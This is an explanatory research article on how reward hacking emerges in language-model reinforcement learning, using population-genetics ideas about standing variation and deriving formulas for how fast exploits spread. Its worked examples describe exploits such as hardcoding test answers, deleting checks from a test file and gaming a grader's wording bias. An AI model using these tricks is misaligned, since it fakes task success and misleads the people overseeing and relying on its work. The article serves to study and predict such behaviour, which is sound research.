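# Pretrained priors as standing variation for reward hacking in language-model reinforcement learning

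## Reward hacking, starting policies and two sources of adaptation

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training earns its reward without doing the task its designers intended. In language models it arises during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces responses, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread, distinguishes two sources of adaptation: variants that some members of a population carry before conditions change, and mutations that arise afterwards. A language model already gives some probability to exploits when reinforcement learning begins, so one can draw the same distinction for reward hacking and ask what it implies about how long an exploit stays rare and how it takes over.

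### One task and three ways to pass it

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A test file in the working directory checks that the function returns 2 for [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5], and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. The reward is 1 if the test file runs without an error and 0 otherwise.

An honest solution sorts the list and returns the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values. A hardcoded solution uses three if-statements to match the three lists in the test file and return 2, 5 and 2.5, so it does not work on any other list. A third response leaves the function empty and deletes the checks from the test file. All three earn a reward of 1 because the reward measures only whether the test file runs without errors.

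A language model assigns a probability to all three responses and to every other response it could give. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses the standard notation, in which π(y | x) is the probability that the model, or "policy", produces the completion y when the prompt is x. The model generates a completion one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many different strings count as hardcoding, because the if-statements could come in another order or a lookup table could replace them, so the probability of hardcoding is the sum of the probabilities of all such strings.

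On the median task, the model might produce an honest solution that passes with probability 0.4, a hardcoded answer with probability 0.002 and altered tests with probability 0.000001, and otherwise make an honest attempt that fails. These figures are invented for illustration, but the model has some such probabilities before anyone writes a reward function.

### Training on rollouts

A rollout is one response that the model samples during training and the reward then scores. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the rollouts that the policy would produce. Researchers call a reward verifiable when a program can compute it; *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) gives exact-match accuracy in mathematics and unit-test success in code as the standard cases. No such program exists for other qualities, such as tone or helpfulness,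 so developers score them with a learned grader, which is itself a language model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a grader used to train a large open-weight model. For open-ended conversation, the grader compared each response with a fixed reference response on nine attributes and returned one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured.

Most of the relevant experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each rollout against the others sampled for the same prompt. If one of eight rollouts on the median task passes, the group's average reward is 0.125. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the passing rollout scores about +2.6 and each failing one about −0.4. The update then raises the probability of the passing response and lowers that of the others. If all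 eight pass or all eight fail, the scores are zero and the group has no effect. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the starting model.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the one passing rollout passed, so the hardcoded solution would have received the same +2.6. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes the general point that the reward only partly specifies the objective, so training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, a hack as readily as a real solution. It lists modifying or deleting tests, special-casing test inputs and exiting early with a success status among the known hacks in software-engineering tasks.

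*Soft-SVeRL* describes verifiable rewards as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. That seems right for a mathematics problem where a program checks the final number against a stored one, but much less so for tests that run in an environment the model can edit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that test-based rewards in software engineering usually evaluate only the final state of the repository, so a model can also pass by retrieving the original fix that human programmers wrote. Learned graders have different flaws. Reflection AI at first rewarded factual answers on five levels, with a confident correct answer above a hedged one, and the policy learned to exploit the grader's tendency to infer confidence from wording. The company switched to three levels (correct, abstained, wrong) and tightened the grader's instructions.

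Here, an exploit, or hack, is a response that earns reward through a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. A function that attempts the task but has a bug is not an exploit, even if it passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies hacking on coding problems with both visible and hidden tests, makes the same distinction. It counts a solution as a hack if the code copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed values designed to pass them.

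Rates of hacking also depend on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* reports hacks as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. An exploit's starting frequency, p0, is its share of all the rollouts the model would produce on the training prompts before any update. With the invented figures above, hardcoding has a starting frequency of 0.2% but makes up 0.5% of the passing solutions. The two numbers can differ greatly on a hard task, where few honest attempts pass.

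### Base model and starting policy

The starting policy of a reinforcement-learning run is the model as it stands when the run begins. It is seldom a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained to predict a large body of text but not yet fine-tuned. Developers commonly train the base model on example responses first, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the examples show how to follow requests. It is therefore often a mistake to credit whatever a model does at the first step of reinforcement learning to its pretraining.

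*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses both routes. Some runs begin from the instruction-tuned versions of four public models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Others begin from the corresponding base models, which are trained on synthetic documents and then on clean instruction data before reinforcement learning on code. If one of these base-model runs shows an exploit at step zero, the exploit could come from pretraining, the synthetic documents or the instruction data, and sampling the starting policy alone is not enough to tell which.

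Fine-tuning can supply a behaviour that was nearly absent. Reflection AI wanted its model to decline factual questions it could not answer, but the initial policy rarely did so. The company reasoned that reinforcement learning could strengthen the behaviour only if it was already present, so it built a fine-tuning set in which 66% of the examples were abstentions. Abstaining is a desired behaviour, but the same mechanism would apply to an exploit that entered fine-tuning data by accident. The effect can be large. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) trained a small model, OLMo-2 1B, on grade-school mathematics problems, using the same base model but different starting policies. Runs that began after supervised fine-tuning improved quickly, while the run without it stayed near zero at first.

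*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions in a text where a model trained with reinforcement learning differs most from its base model. Under one training recipe, DAPO, only about 5% of the tokens that the trained model ranked first at those positions had a base probability below 0.01, and under another, SimpleRL, almost none did. So training mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible. But an exploit is a whole response, which can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is plausible. For example, a string that needs twenty choices with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of 10^-20. The evidence on whole solutions is mixed. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* cites one line of work in which training mainly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve given enough attempts, and other work in which training extends what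 it can solve.

### Standing variation and new mutation in a weed

A gene can exist in several versions, called alleles, and a mutation is a change in the DNA that turns one allele into another. Blackgrass (*Alopecurus myosuroides*) is a weed of European cereal fields. One class of herbicides kills it by blocking ACCase, an enzyme the plant needs to make fatty acids, and a change to a single DNA letter in the ACCase gene can make the plant resistant. Diclofop, the first of these herbicides in France, went on sale in 1978. Resistance is now widespread, and for a long time nobody knew whether the resistant alleles arose after farmers began spraying or were already in the fields.

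Délye, Deulvot and Chauvel (2013), in *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides*, looked for one such allele in dried plants that botanists had collected between 1788 and 1975. Of 734 specimens, 685 yielded usable DNA, and one of these, picked near Bordeaux in July 1888, carried a single copy of the allele. Each plant has two copies of the gene, so the frequency is 1 in 1,370, or 7.3 × 10^-4. Weed scientists had assumed that resistance alleles start at about the mutation rate for a single DNA position, roughly 10^-9. A frequency estimated from one carrier is uncertain, and Délye and colleagues concede that botanists liked to collect vigorous specimens, which may have favoured carriers of this allele. But even the lower end of their 99% confidence interval, 2.6 × 10^-5, is four orders of magnitude above the mutation rate.

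In genetics, standing variation is the set of variants a population already contains when selection begins. *Deep haplotype analyses of target‐site resistance locus ACCase in blackgrass* found resistant versions of the gene at frequencies of 0.3% to 2.0% in two organic fields that had not been treated with herbicide since at least 1980. This is weaker evidence of standing variation than the herbarium plant because, as Délye and colleagues warn, pollen from nearby sprayed fields can carry resistance into organic ones.

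When spraying starts, the resistant plants leave most of the offspring, and their allele can rise from rare to predominant in what is called a selective sweep. The sweep is hard if all the resistant copies descend from one original copy and soft if they descend from several. Geneticists can often tell which occurred from the haplotype, the stretch of DNA around the mutation, because copies with separate origins tend to have different haplotypes. Kersten, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass*, found known resistance mutations in the ACCase gene in 27 field populations, 23 of which had at least two resistant haplotypes.

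Kersten and colleagues also simulated 30 generations of spraying in a population of 42,000 plants. Resistance arose from standing variation in 25.5% of the runs and from new mutations alone in 4.2%. The new mutations spread slowly for about the first 10 to 15 generations, and many disappeared by chance while still rare. The simulations produced fewer soft sweeps than the real fields contained, which Kersten and colleagues attributed to underestimating the population size.

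A soft sweep does not prove that the variants existed beforehand. In *Soft sweeps*, Hermisson and Pennings (2005) showed mathematically that both standing variation and new mutations are likely to produce soft sweeps if mutation is frequent enough or selection is strong enough. Researchers disagree about how common soft sweeps are in nature, and Johri, Stephan and Jensen (2022) are sceptical in *Soft selective sweeps*.

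### The correspondence, term by term

Reflection AI took inspiration from population genetics to forecast which behaviours reinforcement learning would amplify. The forecast was based on how common each behaviour was at the start and how much reward it earned relative to the alternatives. The table shows how the two fields correspond, using the median task as an example and assuming 64 rollouts per training step.

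| Population genetics | Reinforcement learning on a language model | Median task |
|---|---|---|
| Variant (allele) | Type of response | Hardcoded test answers |
| Frequency of the variant | Probability of that type on the training prompts; p0 at the start | 0.002 |
| Generation | Training step | One round of sampling, scoring and updating |
| Population size | Rollouts per step, N | 64 |
| Change of environment | Start of training on a flawed reward | A reward of 1 for any clean run of the test file |
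| Selective advantage | Reward of the exploit minus the policy's average reward on the same prompts | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Selective sweep | Rise of an exploit from rare to dominant | Most rollouts hardcode the answers |
| Separate original copies | Separately sampled versions of an exploit | If-statements in one rollout, a lookup table in another |

The selective advantage depends on the policy as well as on the exploit. At the start of training on the median task, an honest solution that passes has the same advantage as hardcoding, 0.6, so hardcoding becomes more common relative to failing attempts but not relative to honest solutions. If the task were so hard that the policy solved it 1% of the time, hardcoding would have an advantage of about 0.99, and training would have far fewer honest successes to reinforce alongside it.

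In both fields, a larger population supplies more variants. In a study of drug resistance in HIV, *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016) put the line between hard and soft sweeps at about one adaptive mutation per generation in the whole population. Below that rate, the first successful mutant is likely to take over before a second one spreads. The number of rollouts per step plays a similar role in reinforcement learning, but a policy stores its probabilities in its weights, so an exploit missing from one step's sample is not extinct in the way a lost allele is.

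To measure the sweep, researchers need to define its start and end. Onset is the training step at which the hack rate, the share of rollouts that contain the exploit, crosses a stated threshold. The latent period is the number of training steps before onset. Studies choose different thresholds, so their latent periods are not directly comparable.

Mutation is the hardest biological term to match, and the table has no row for it. Reinforcement learning has no copying error that turns an honest solution into a hardcoded one. The nearest equivalent is an indirect effect of training. An update that rewards some responses also changes the probability of others that share tokens or patterns with them. This can make an exploit that the starting policy would almost never have produced likely enough to be sampled.

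### A working definition of "new"

Biologists can separate the two sources of adaptation by asking whether the allele existed when selection began. This test fails for a language model because softmax never returns exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that every finite completion the generation rules permit has a positive probability, as long as nothing masks part of the distribution. Some sampling settings mask it by cutting off the least likely tokens. The coding runs in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0, which leave the distribution whole. In such a run, every exploit that fits within the length limit is literally present from the start, so none would count as new.

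*The Invisible Leash* also supplies the way out. If the probability of a success lies far below one over the number of samples, the samples will rarely contain it, whatever its nominal probability. The definition adopted here turns this into an expected count over a whole training run. With N rollouts per step, T steps and a starting frequency p0, the number of times that the unchanged starting policy would be expected to sample the exploit is

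n = N × T × p0.

An exploit belongs to the standing variation if n is well above 1 and is effectively new if n is well below 1. The chance that it appears at least once is about 1 − e^(−n), which is 95% for n = 3 and 5% for n = 0.05. Between those values neither label is very informative, so reporting n itself is better.

The coding runs just mentioned lasted 500 steps with a batch size of 64. If the batch counts individual rollouts, a run contains 32,000 of them. With the invented frequencies for the median task, the unchanged policy would hardcode the answers about 64 times in such a run, so hardcoding is standing variation. It would alter the test file 0.032 times, which means a 3% chance of this happening at all, so that exploit is effectively new. But Reflection AI generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks of training, and an exploit with the same starting frequency of one in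 a million would turn up about 100 times in that many rollouts. Whether an exploit is standing or new therefore depends on the run as well as the exploit, and a larger training budget turns new exploits into standing ones even if the model stays the same.

The count n assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. Once training has reinforced a standing exploit, it will appear far more often than expected from n. An effectively new exploit may also appear, either by chance, with the probability given by the formula, or because updates made for other reasons have raised its probability above p0. The count also doesn't show how an exploit is distributed across prompts. An exploit that occurs in 10% of rollouts on 1% of prompts, and nowhere else, has the same p0 as one that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts on every prompt, but GRPO will treat the two quite differently because it compares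 rollouts within a prompt.

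## How an exploit's starting probability sets the time to takeover

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an exploit until the policy samples it, so the latent period is the wait for the first sample plus the time the exploit then takes to grow. Population geneticists divide the spread of a beneficial mutation in the same way. *The clarifying role of time series data in the population genetics* (Feder, Pennings and Petrov, 2021) gives rough formulas for drug resistance in HIV. If θ beneficial mutations enter the virus population each generation, and each gives its carriers an advantage s, it takes about 1/(θs) generations for one to appear that goes on to spread. That mutation then takes about ln(Ns)/s generations to spread through a population of N viruses.

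Both parts have counterparts in reinforcement learning, although the effect of a low starting frequency depends on the update rule. Formulas without a named source are this reference's own derivations for idealized policies, with the steps shown so that readers can check them.

### Waiting for the first sample

With N rollouts per step and a starting frequency of p0, the exploit appears N × p0 times per step on average. If N × p0 is well below 1, it is also roughly the chance that a step contains the exploit at all, so the exploit first appears after about 1/(N × p0) steps.

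In a run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts each, an exploit with a starting frequency of 0.16% first appears after about 5 steps, and the unchanged starting policy would sample it about 20 times in total. An exploit with a starting frequency of one in a million would take about 7,800 steps on average to appear, and the chance that it appears at all in the 100 steps is 1.3%.

The wait varies a lot around this average. In about one run in ten, the exploit is first sampled within a tenth of the average wait, and in one in twenty the wait is more than three times the average. Two runs with the same starting policy and reward can therefore begin to hack at very different steps if the exploit is effectively new. The variation matters much less for a standing exploit, which appears within a few steps anyway.

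### Growth under three update rules

After the first sample, the time to takeover depends on how strongly each update raises the probability of a rare response. The simplest model has two types of response, the exploit and everything else. The exploit has probability p, which is determined by a single score, the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising z by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. If the exploit earns D more reward than everything else, the expected reward rises with z at the rate D × p(1 − p).

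The plain policy gradient moves z in proportion to this slope, with a learning rate h. So z rises by hD × p(1 − p) per step, and

change in p per step = hD × p²(1 − p)².

Rarity slows the exploit twice. The policy seldom samples a rare exploit, which makes the gradient small, and the softmax then turns any movement in z into an even smaller movement in p. Treating the steps as continuous time and integrating from p0 to one half gives a growth time of

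T = [2 ln((1 − p0)/p0) + (1 − 2p0)/(p0(1 − p0))] / (hD).

For a rare exploit the second term dominates, and it is close to 1/p0.

The natural gradient removes one of the two slowdowns. It divides the gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how much the policy's distribution changes when a parameter moves, which equals p(1 − p) in this model. Now z rises by a constant hD per step, and

change in p per step = hD × p(1 − p).

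This is the replicator equation for two types. The exploit's advantage over the policy's average reward is D(1 − p), and its share grows in proportion to that advantage. The growth time is only

T = ln((1 − p0)/p0) / (hD).

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the natural gradient on a softmax policy is equivalent to replicator dynamics. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the same step is multiplicative weights, an older algorithm that multiplies each option's probability by an exponential of its advantage and then rescales. Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) explain in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* that standard models of evolution under weak selection amount to a discrete form of the replicator equation. They also note that replicator dynamics does not explore new strategies, so a type with a probability of exactly zero stays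 at zero.

GRPO follows a third rule, because it standardizes rewards within each group. In a very large group the standard deviation, or spread, of the rewards is D × sqrt(p(1 − p)), so the standardized gap between the exploit and everything else is 1/sqrt(p(1 − p)), which is large when the exploit is rare. Then z rises by h × sqrt(p(1 − p)) per step, p rises by h × (p(1 − p))^1.5, and

T = 2(1 − 2p0)/sqrt(p0(1 − p0)) / h.

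The reward gap D cancels out of the growth equation, so an exploit that earns slightly more than everything else grows as fast as one that earns far more, as long as nothing else makes the rewards vary. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for GRPO with an error-free grader. The growing type in that paper is the correct answer, but the mathematics is the same for any type that earns the higher reward.

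| Update rule | Unit of time | Growth time from p0 = 1% | Growth time from p0 = 0.01% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient (replicator) | 1/(hD) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2 times |
| Standardized reward, large groups | 1/h | 19.7 | 200 | 10 times |
| Plain policy gradient | 1/(hD) | 108 | 10,017 | 93 times |

Only the last column is comparable across rows, because h has a different effect under each rule. h is also not the learning rate in a training script, since a real model has no single score for an exploit and changes to billions of weights together shift its probability. The formulas therefore predict how the wait changes with p0 better than they predict the number of steps. The natural test is to plant the same kind of exploit at several starting frequencies.

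The rules also predict different curves. Under the plain gradient, an exploit that starts at 1% spends 88% of its growth time below 10%, so the hack rate looks flat for most of the latent period and then climbs steeply. Under the replicator equation it spends about half the time below 10%.

An exploit usually has several versions, which can slow its spread. In Rad and colleagues' equation for many response types, the growth rate includes the sum of the squared shares of the versions. If the competing responses are very diverse, ten equally common versions would start to spread about a tenth as fast as a single version with the same total probability. This calculation gives each version an independent score. In a language model, rewarding one hardcoded answer probably raises the others' scores too, so the real slowdown should be smaller.

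### Evidence for the growth equations

Rad and colleagues tested on a real model whether wrong answers spread or shrink, but not how their growth depends on p0. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and randomly flipped test results at chosen rates. Their equation predicts that wrong answers will spread when they are more likely to pass than right ones. When 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones passed, the share of validation problems solved at the first attempt fell from about 13% to 0.16%. The share barely changed when both passed half the time, and it rose whenever right answers were more likely to pass.

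Rad and colleagues conclude from this and their theory that noise in the reward mostly affects how fast a model learns, not the outcome, provided that the grader is better than chance. This conclusion doesn't extend to exploits, because random flips give every wrong answer the same chance of passing, whereas a hardcoded answer passes every time. A hardcoded answer can therefore have an advantage even when the grader as a whole favours correct answers.

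The equations also assume that training changes the shares of existing response types but not the types themselves. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were the same apart from the label. The experiment shows that training can reweight existing types, but because the fine-tuning deliberately created two distinct ones, it is little evidence of how cleanly a natural exploit would separate from other behaviour.

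A model of smooth growth may be too simple. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and Singhal, 2026) models the training dynamics as a damped oscillator, which can overshoot and swing back instead of rising steadily. The paper reproduces the change from steady to oscillating behaviour in a softmax bandit, a toy problem with a fixed set of responses, but leaves a demonstration on deep networks to future work.

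### Lone successes in small groups

The tenfold increase for standardized rewards assumes that every group contains the exploit in its expected proportion. With 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt, most groups contain no copy of a rare exploit. Suppose that only the exploit earns a reward, and that one of G rollouts is an exploit. The group's average reward is 1/G and its standard deviation is sqrt(G − 1)/G, so the standardized advantage of the exploit is

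(1 − 1/G) / (sqrt(G − 1)/G) = sqrt(G − 1).

The standardized advantage of a lone exploit is +2.6 in a group of 8, as in the median-task example, and +7.9 in a group of 64. It does not depend on p, so standardization can't raise the advantage any further once an exploit is rare enough to appear alone.

When G × p0 is far below 1, about G × p of the groups contain an exploit, and each of them contributes sqrt(G − 1)/G to the average update of z. So z rises by about h × p × sqrt(G − 1) per step, and the growth time is roughly

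T = 1 / (h × p0 × sqrt(G − 1)).

The growth time is proportional to 1/p0, as it is under the plain gradient. With groups of 8, lowering the starting frequency p0 from 1% to 0.01% makes the growth time nearly 90 times longer. The tenfold figure applies only to exploits whose starting frequency is well above 1/G, where G is the group size.

Whether the latent period is mostly a wait for the first sampled exploit depends on h. With 128 rollouts per step in groups of 8, each sampled exploit raises z by about h/48. If h is 1, the policy must sample the exploit about 48 times before its odds grow by a factor of 2.7, so the wait for the first sample is a small part of the latent period. If h is 48 or more, one sample is enough, and the wait for it makes up most of the latent period. The growth formula already averages over steps in which no exploit appears, so adding the wait for the first sample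 would count those steps twice.

The replicator equation has the same limitation. Its logarithmic takeover time assumes that the policy updates every type at every step, but a run with N rollouts per step gets no information about a type it hasn't sampled. If N × p0 is well below 1, an exploit with starting probability p0 takes about 1/(N × p0) steps on average to first appear, whichever update rule the developers choose.

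### Competition from honest solutions

In most runs the model can also earn rewards honestly. If an exploit with probability p always earns 1 and other responses succeed at a rate q, the policy's average reward is p + (1 − p)q. The exploit's advantage over this average is (1 − p)(1 − q), or about 1 − q while the exploit is rare. Under the plain gradient the growth time is proportional to 1/(1 − q), so the exploit takes about 20 times as long to spread on a task the model solves honestly 95% of the time as on one it solves honestly 1% of the time.

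Under GRPO, honest success also weakens the speedup that standardization gives a rare exploit. The speedup comes from dividing by a small spread in rewards, which makes the exploit's advantage large, but honest answers that already succeed fairly often keep the spread wide. For p far below q, the standardized gap is about sqrt((1 − q)/q), which does not depend on p, so the wait becomes proportional to 1/p0 even in large groups. An exploit that starts at 1% needs about 20/h steps if nothing else earns a reward, but almost 90/h steps if 40% of other responses do.

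These formulas hold q constant, but training also improves honest solutions. In a softmax policy with a separate score for each type of response, the plain gradient moves each score in proportion to the type's probability times its advantage. With the invented figures for the median task, honest solutions that pass are 200 times as common as hardcoding, so their score rises 200 times as fast at first. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among types that share the highest reward, the ratio of a more likely type to a less likely one keeps growing. Under the replicator equation, this ratio would stay the same.

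Training can initially favour a more common response over a rare one that earns more. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action starts at 5% and one of the inferior actions at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the best action starts at 1% and that inferior action at 5%, the policy first moves towards the inferior action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to escape. The delay can be worse in problems with several states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs one in which the best action's score keeps dropping early in training and remains the lowest.

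The research group Geodesic applied this kind of model to hacking. In its simulation, a hack always works, while faithful attempts earn an average of q = 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks. If hacking and faithful attempts start out equally likely, the policy learns to hack. If hacking starts out much rarer, the policy learns the faithful solution first and turns to hacking only after much more training. A good faithful solution can therefore delay hacking for a long time, but hacking still earns more unless q reaches 1.

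### The threshold set by a KL penalty

Without a penalty, a low starting frequency only delays an exploit in these models. A KL penalty can stop it from ever becoming dominant. Suppose that training maximizes the expected reward minus b times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/b) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With two types of response, the final odds of the exploit are

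p/(1 − p) = p0/(1 − p0) × exp(D/b).

The exploit can make up more than half of the responses only if its starting odds, p0/(1 − p0), exceed exp(−D/b).

With D = 1 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 4.5 × 10^-5, or about one in 22,000. On the median task, D is 0.6, which raises the threshold to 0.25%. Hardcoding starts at 0.2% of responses and would settle at about 45%, while altered tests start at one in a million and would settle at about 0.04%. More training steps would not change these figures. Rad and colleagues also find that a KL penalty makes the policy settle at an intermediate point, although their equation has different weights for the reward and the penalty, so the point is different.

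The threshold for the median task is probably too pessimistic. Setting D to 1 − q assumes that the policy can't change how often honest attempts succeed, but a real policy can learn to produce more of the honest solutions that pass. Those solutions earn the same reward as hardcoding, so the penalty preserves the original 200-to-1 ratio of passing honest solutions to hardcoding, and hardcoding would stay at or below about 0.5% however weak the penalty. The threshold is a better guide on tasks where honest attempts can't reliably succeed. It also assumes raw rewards; if training standardizes them, D changes with the policy.

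The solution has the form of Bayes's rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(reward/b) as the likelihood. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, makes the same connection between Bayesian updating and evolution. Each hypothesis is a competing type, and its probability is that type's share of the population, starting from the prior. Fitness is proportional to likelihood.

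### Which source is likelier in genetics

Pennings (2007), in *Models of adaptation and speciation*, reprints *Soft sweeps*, the 2005 paper in which she and Joachim Hermisson calculated how likely a population is to adapt from each source. Their model follows individuals with two copies of each gene in a population of effective size Ne, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of chance fluctuation. An allele that was neutral or harmful becomes beneficial when the environment changes. An individual with two copies had a disadvantage s_d before the change and has an advantage s_b after it, and mutation produces the allele at a rate u. Hermisson and Pennings scale these quantities by population size:

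α_b = 2Ne × s_b, α_d = 2Ne × s_d and Θ = 4Ne × u.

The dominance coefficients k′ (before the change) and k (after it) are the fraction of the full effect that a single copy has. The paper writes these as h′ and h, and elapsed time as G. The formulas below use k′ and k for dominance and τ for elapsed time, because h and G already stand for the learning rate and the group size.

The probability that the population adapts from standing variation is

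P_sgv ≈ 1 − (1 + R)^(−Θ), where R = 2kα_b / (2k′α_d + 1).

R compares the new advantage with the forces that acted on the allele before the change, namely selection against it and random drift. The probability that a successful new mutation arises within a time τ, measured in units of 2Ne generations, is

P_new = 1 − exp(−Θ × kα_b × τ).

If the allele has taken over or is certain to do so, the probability that at least some of its copies came from standing variation is P_sgv / (P_sgv + (1 − P_sgv) × P_new).

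Standing variation is the more likely source of an adaptation when selection is weak both before and after the change, or when a strong advantage is combined with a high mutation rate. New mutations are more likely to be responsible when selection is strong and mutation is rare. The following examples use k = k′ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the time that Hermisson and Pennings use in their own comparison. For a weakly beneficial allele that was previously neutral (α_b = 10, α_d = 0) with rare mutation (Θ = 0.004), the formulas give standing variation a 91% share of adaptations, although the population adapts only about 1% of the time. For a strongly beneficial allele that was previously harmful (α_b = 10,000, α_d = 100), the share is 3% at the same mutation rate and 84% at a rate a hundred times as high.

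This is because P_sgv depends only on the logarithm of the advantage, while the exponent in P_new is proportional to the advantage itself. A strong allele that rarely arises is probably absent when the environment changes, but each new copy has a fair chance of spreading. If mutation is frequent, copies are already present and can start spreading before new ones arise.

The dispute over soft sweeps is partly about how often either situation occurs in nature. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* classifies most of its candidate sweeps as soft sweeps on standing variation. It suggests that a large mutational target (many possible mutations affecting the same trait) could make a useful variant likely to exist before selection begins. *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* criticises such claims and stresses that the allele must have reached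 an appreciable frequency before selection began to favour it.

The idea of a mutational target carries over fairly well, since an exploit that many different strings can carry out tends to have a higher p0. But Hermisson and Pennings's formulas can't be applied to p0. A language model's p0 comes from text and fine-tuning data rather than a balance between mutation and selection, so Θ and α_d have no direct equivalents. Their result about weak selection also depends on the loss of beneficial mutations by chance, which has no counterpart in policies.

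### Why mutations vanish and sampled exploits don't

Pennings explains this loss with a population in which every individual has either no offspring or two. A mutant with a 10% advantage has a 55% chance of two offspring and a 45% chance of none. The mutation therefore has a 45% chance of disappearing in the first generation, and if it survives, each of its two copies faces the same risk. The probability L that all copies eventually disappear satisfies

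L = 0.45 + 0.55 × L²,

which gives L = 0.82. The mutation takes over only 18% of the time, despite a large advantage. J. B. S. Haldane's classic approximation puts the chance at 2s, or 20% in this case, when the number of offspring has a variance of 1. Pennings notes that biologists expect most beneficial mutations to have advantages below 1%, so fewer than one in fifty of them would survive.

Standing variation helps because it can supply many copies of an allele at once. If fifty individuals carry the allele and each copy has an independent 2% chance of lasting success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, compared with 2% for a single new mutation with the same advantage. The waiting time in Feder, Pennings and Petrov's formula is 1/(θs) rather than 1/θ because a population usually has to produce many beneficial mutations before one escapes early loss.

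A sampled exploit doesn't run the same risk, because its probability is stored in the policy's weights. If the exploit appears once and earns the only reward in its group, it becomes slightly more likely. If it is then missing from the next hundred steps and no other response earns a reward, GRPO makes no reward-based update, so the exploit keeps the probability it gained. The first wait is therefore 1/(N × p0) steps, which doesn't need to be divided again by the selective advantage.

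Chance still affects whether a policy learns to hack. Rad and colleagues compare the random error from finite groups to genetic drift and show that the typical fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the group size. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting policies that avoided hacking under the average dynamics learned to hack in a few of the sampled runs because a hack turned up early by chance. Conversely, a series of steps that reward only honest answers can make a standing exploit so rare that it would no longer be expected to appear in the rest of the run, though later updates, including those on other prompts, can make it more likely again.

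## Planted keyword rewards: one kind of exploit at six starting frequencies

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is nearly a direct test of the growth laws, because it varies little except the exploit's starting frequency. The company rewarded a small model for using one word that the prompt never mentioned. It did this with six words, which the model used at very different rates before training.

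### A reward for an unmentioned word

The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters and had already been through instruction tuning. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. In most of the experiments the prompt asked for a short text that met a list of mechanical conditions. One prompt, for example, asked for exactly five sentences on the benefits of exercise, all in lower case, without commas and with the word "energy" at least twice, among other conditions. A program checked the conditions and computed a visible reward. The hidden reward was 1 if the text contained the planted word, such as "silver", and 0 otherwise. Training used the mixture

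(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where w is the weight of the hidden part.

A planted word is easy to count because a response either contains it or doesn't. It is also an unusually easy exploit. A model can add "silver" to a text that still meets every condition, whereas a hardcoded answer replaces the work that a test should check.

For the comparison of starting frequencies, Prime Intellect dropped the conditions and asked only for a story about an ancient forest. It chose six words by trial and error, ranging from natural to out of place in such a story, and trained the model on each word separately. Onset here is the step at which half of the rollouts contain the word. *Advanced Configurations*, in the documentation for Prime Intellect's service, defines batch size as a number of rollouts, so a run contains 12,800 rollouts.

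| Word | Starting frequency | Expected occurrences in 12,800 rollouts from the unchanged policy | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 20 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 40 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 60 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 200 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 1,000 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 10,700 | 0 |

Prime Intellect published these results on its own blog, where it also offered free credits for similar experiments on its service. The post gives one result per word and reports no repeats, so readers can't tell from the table how much the onset for a single word varies by chance.

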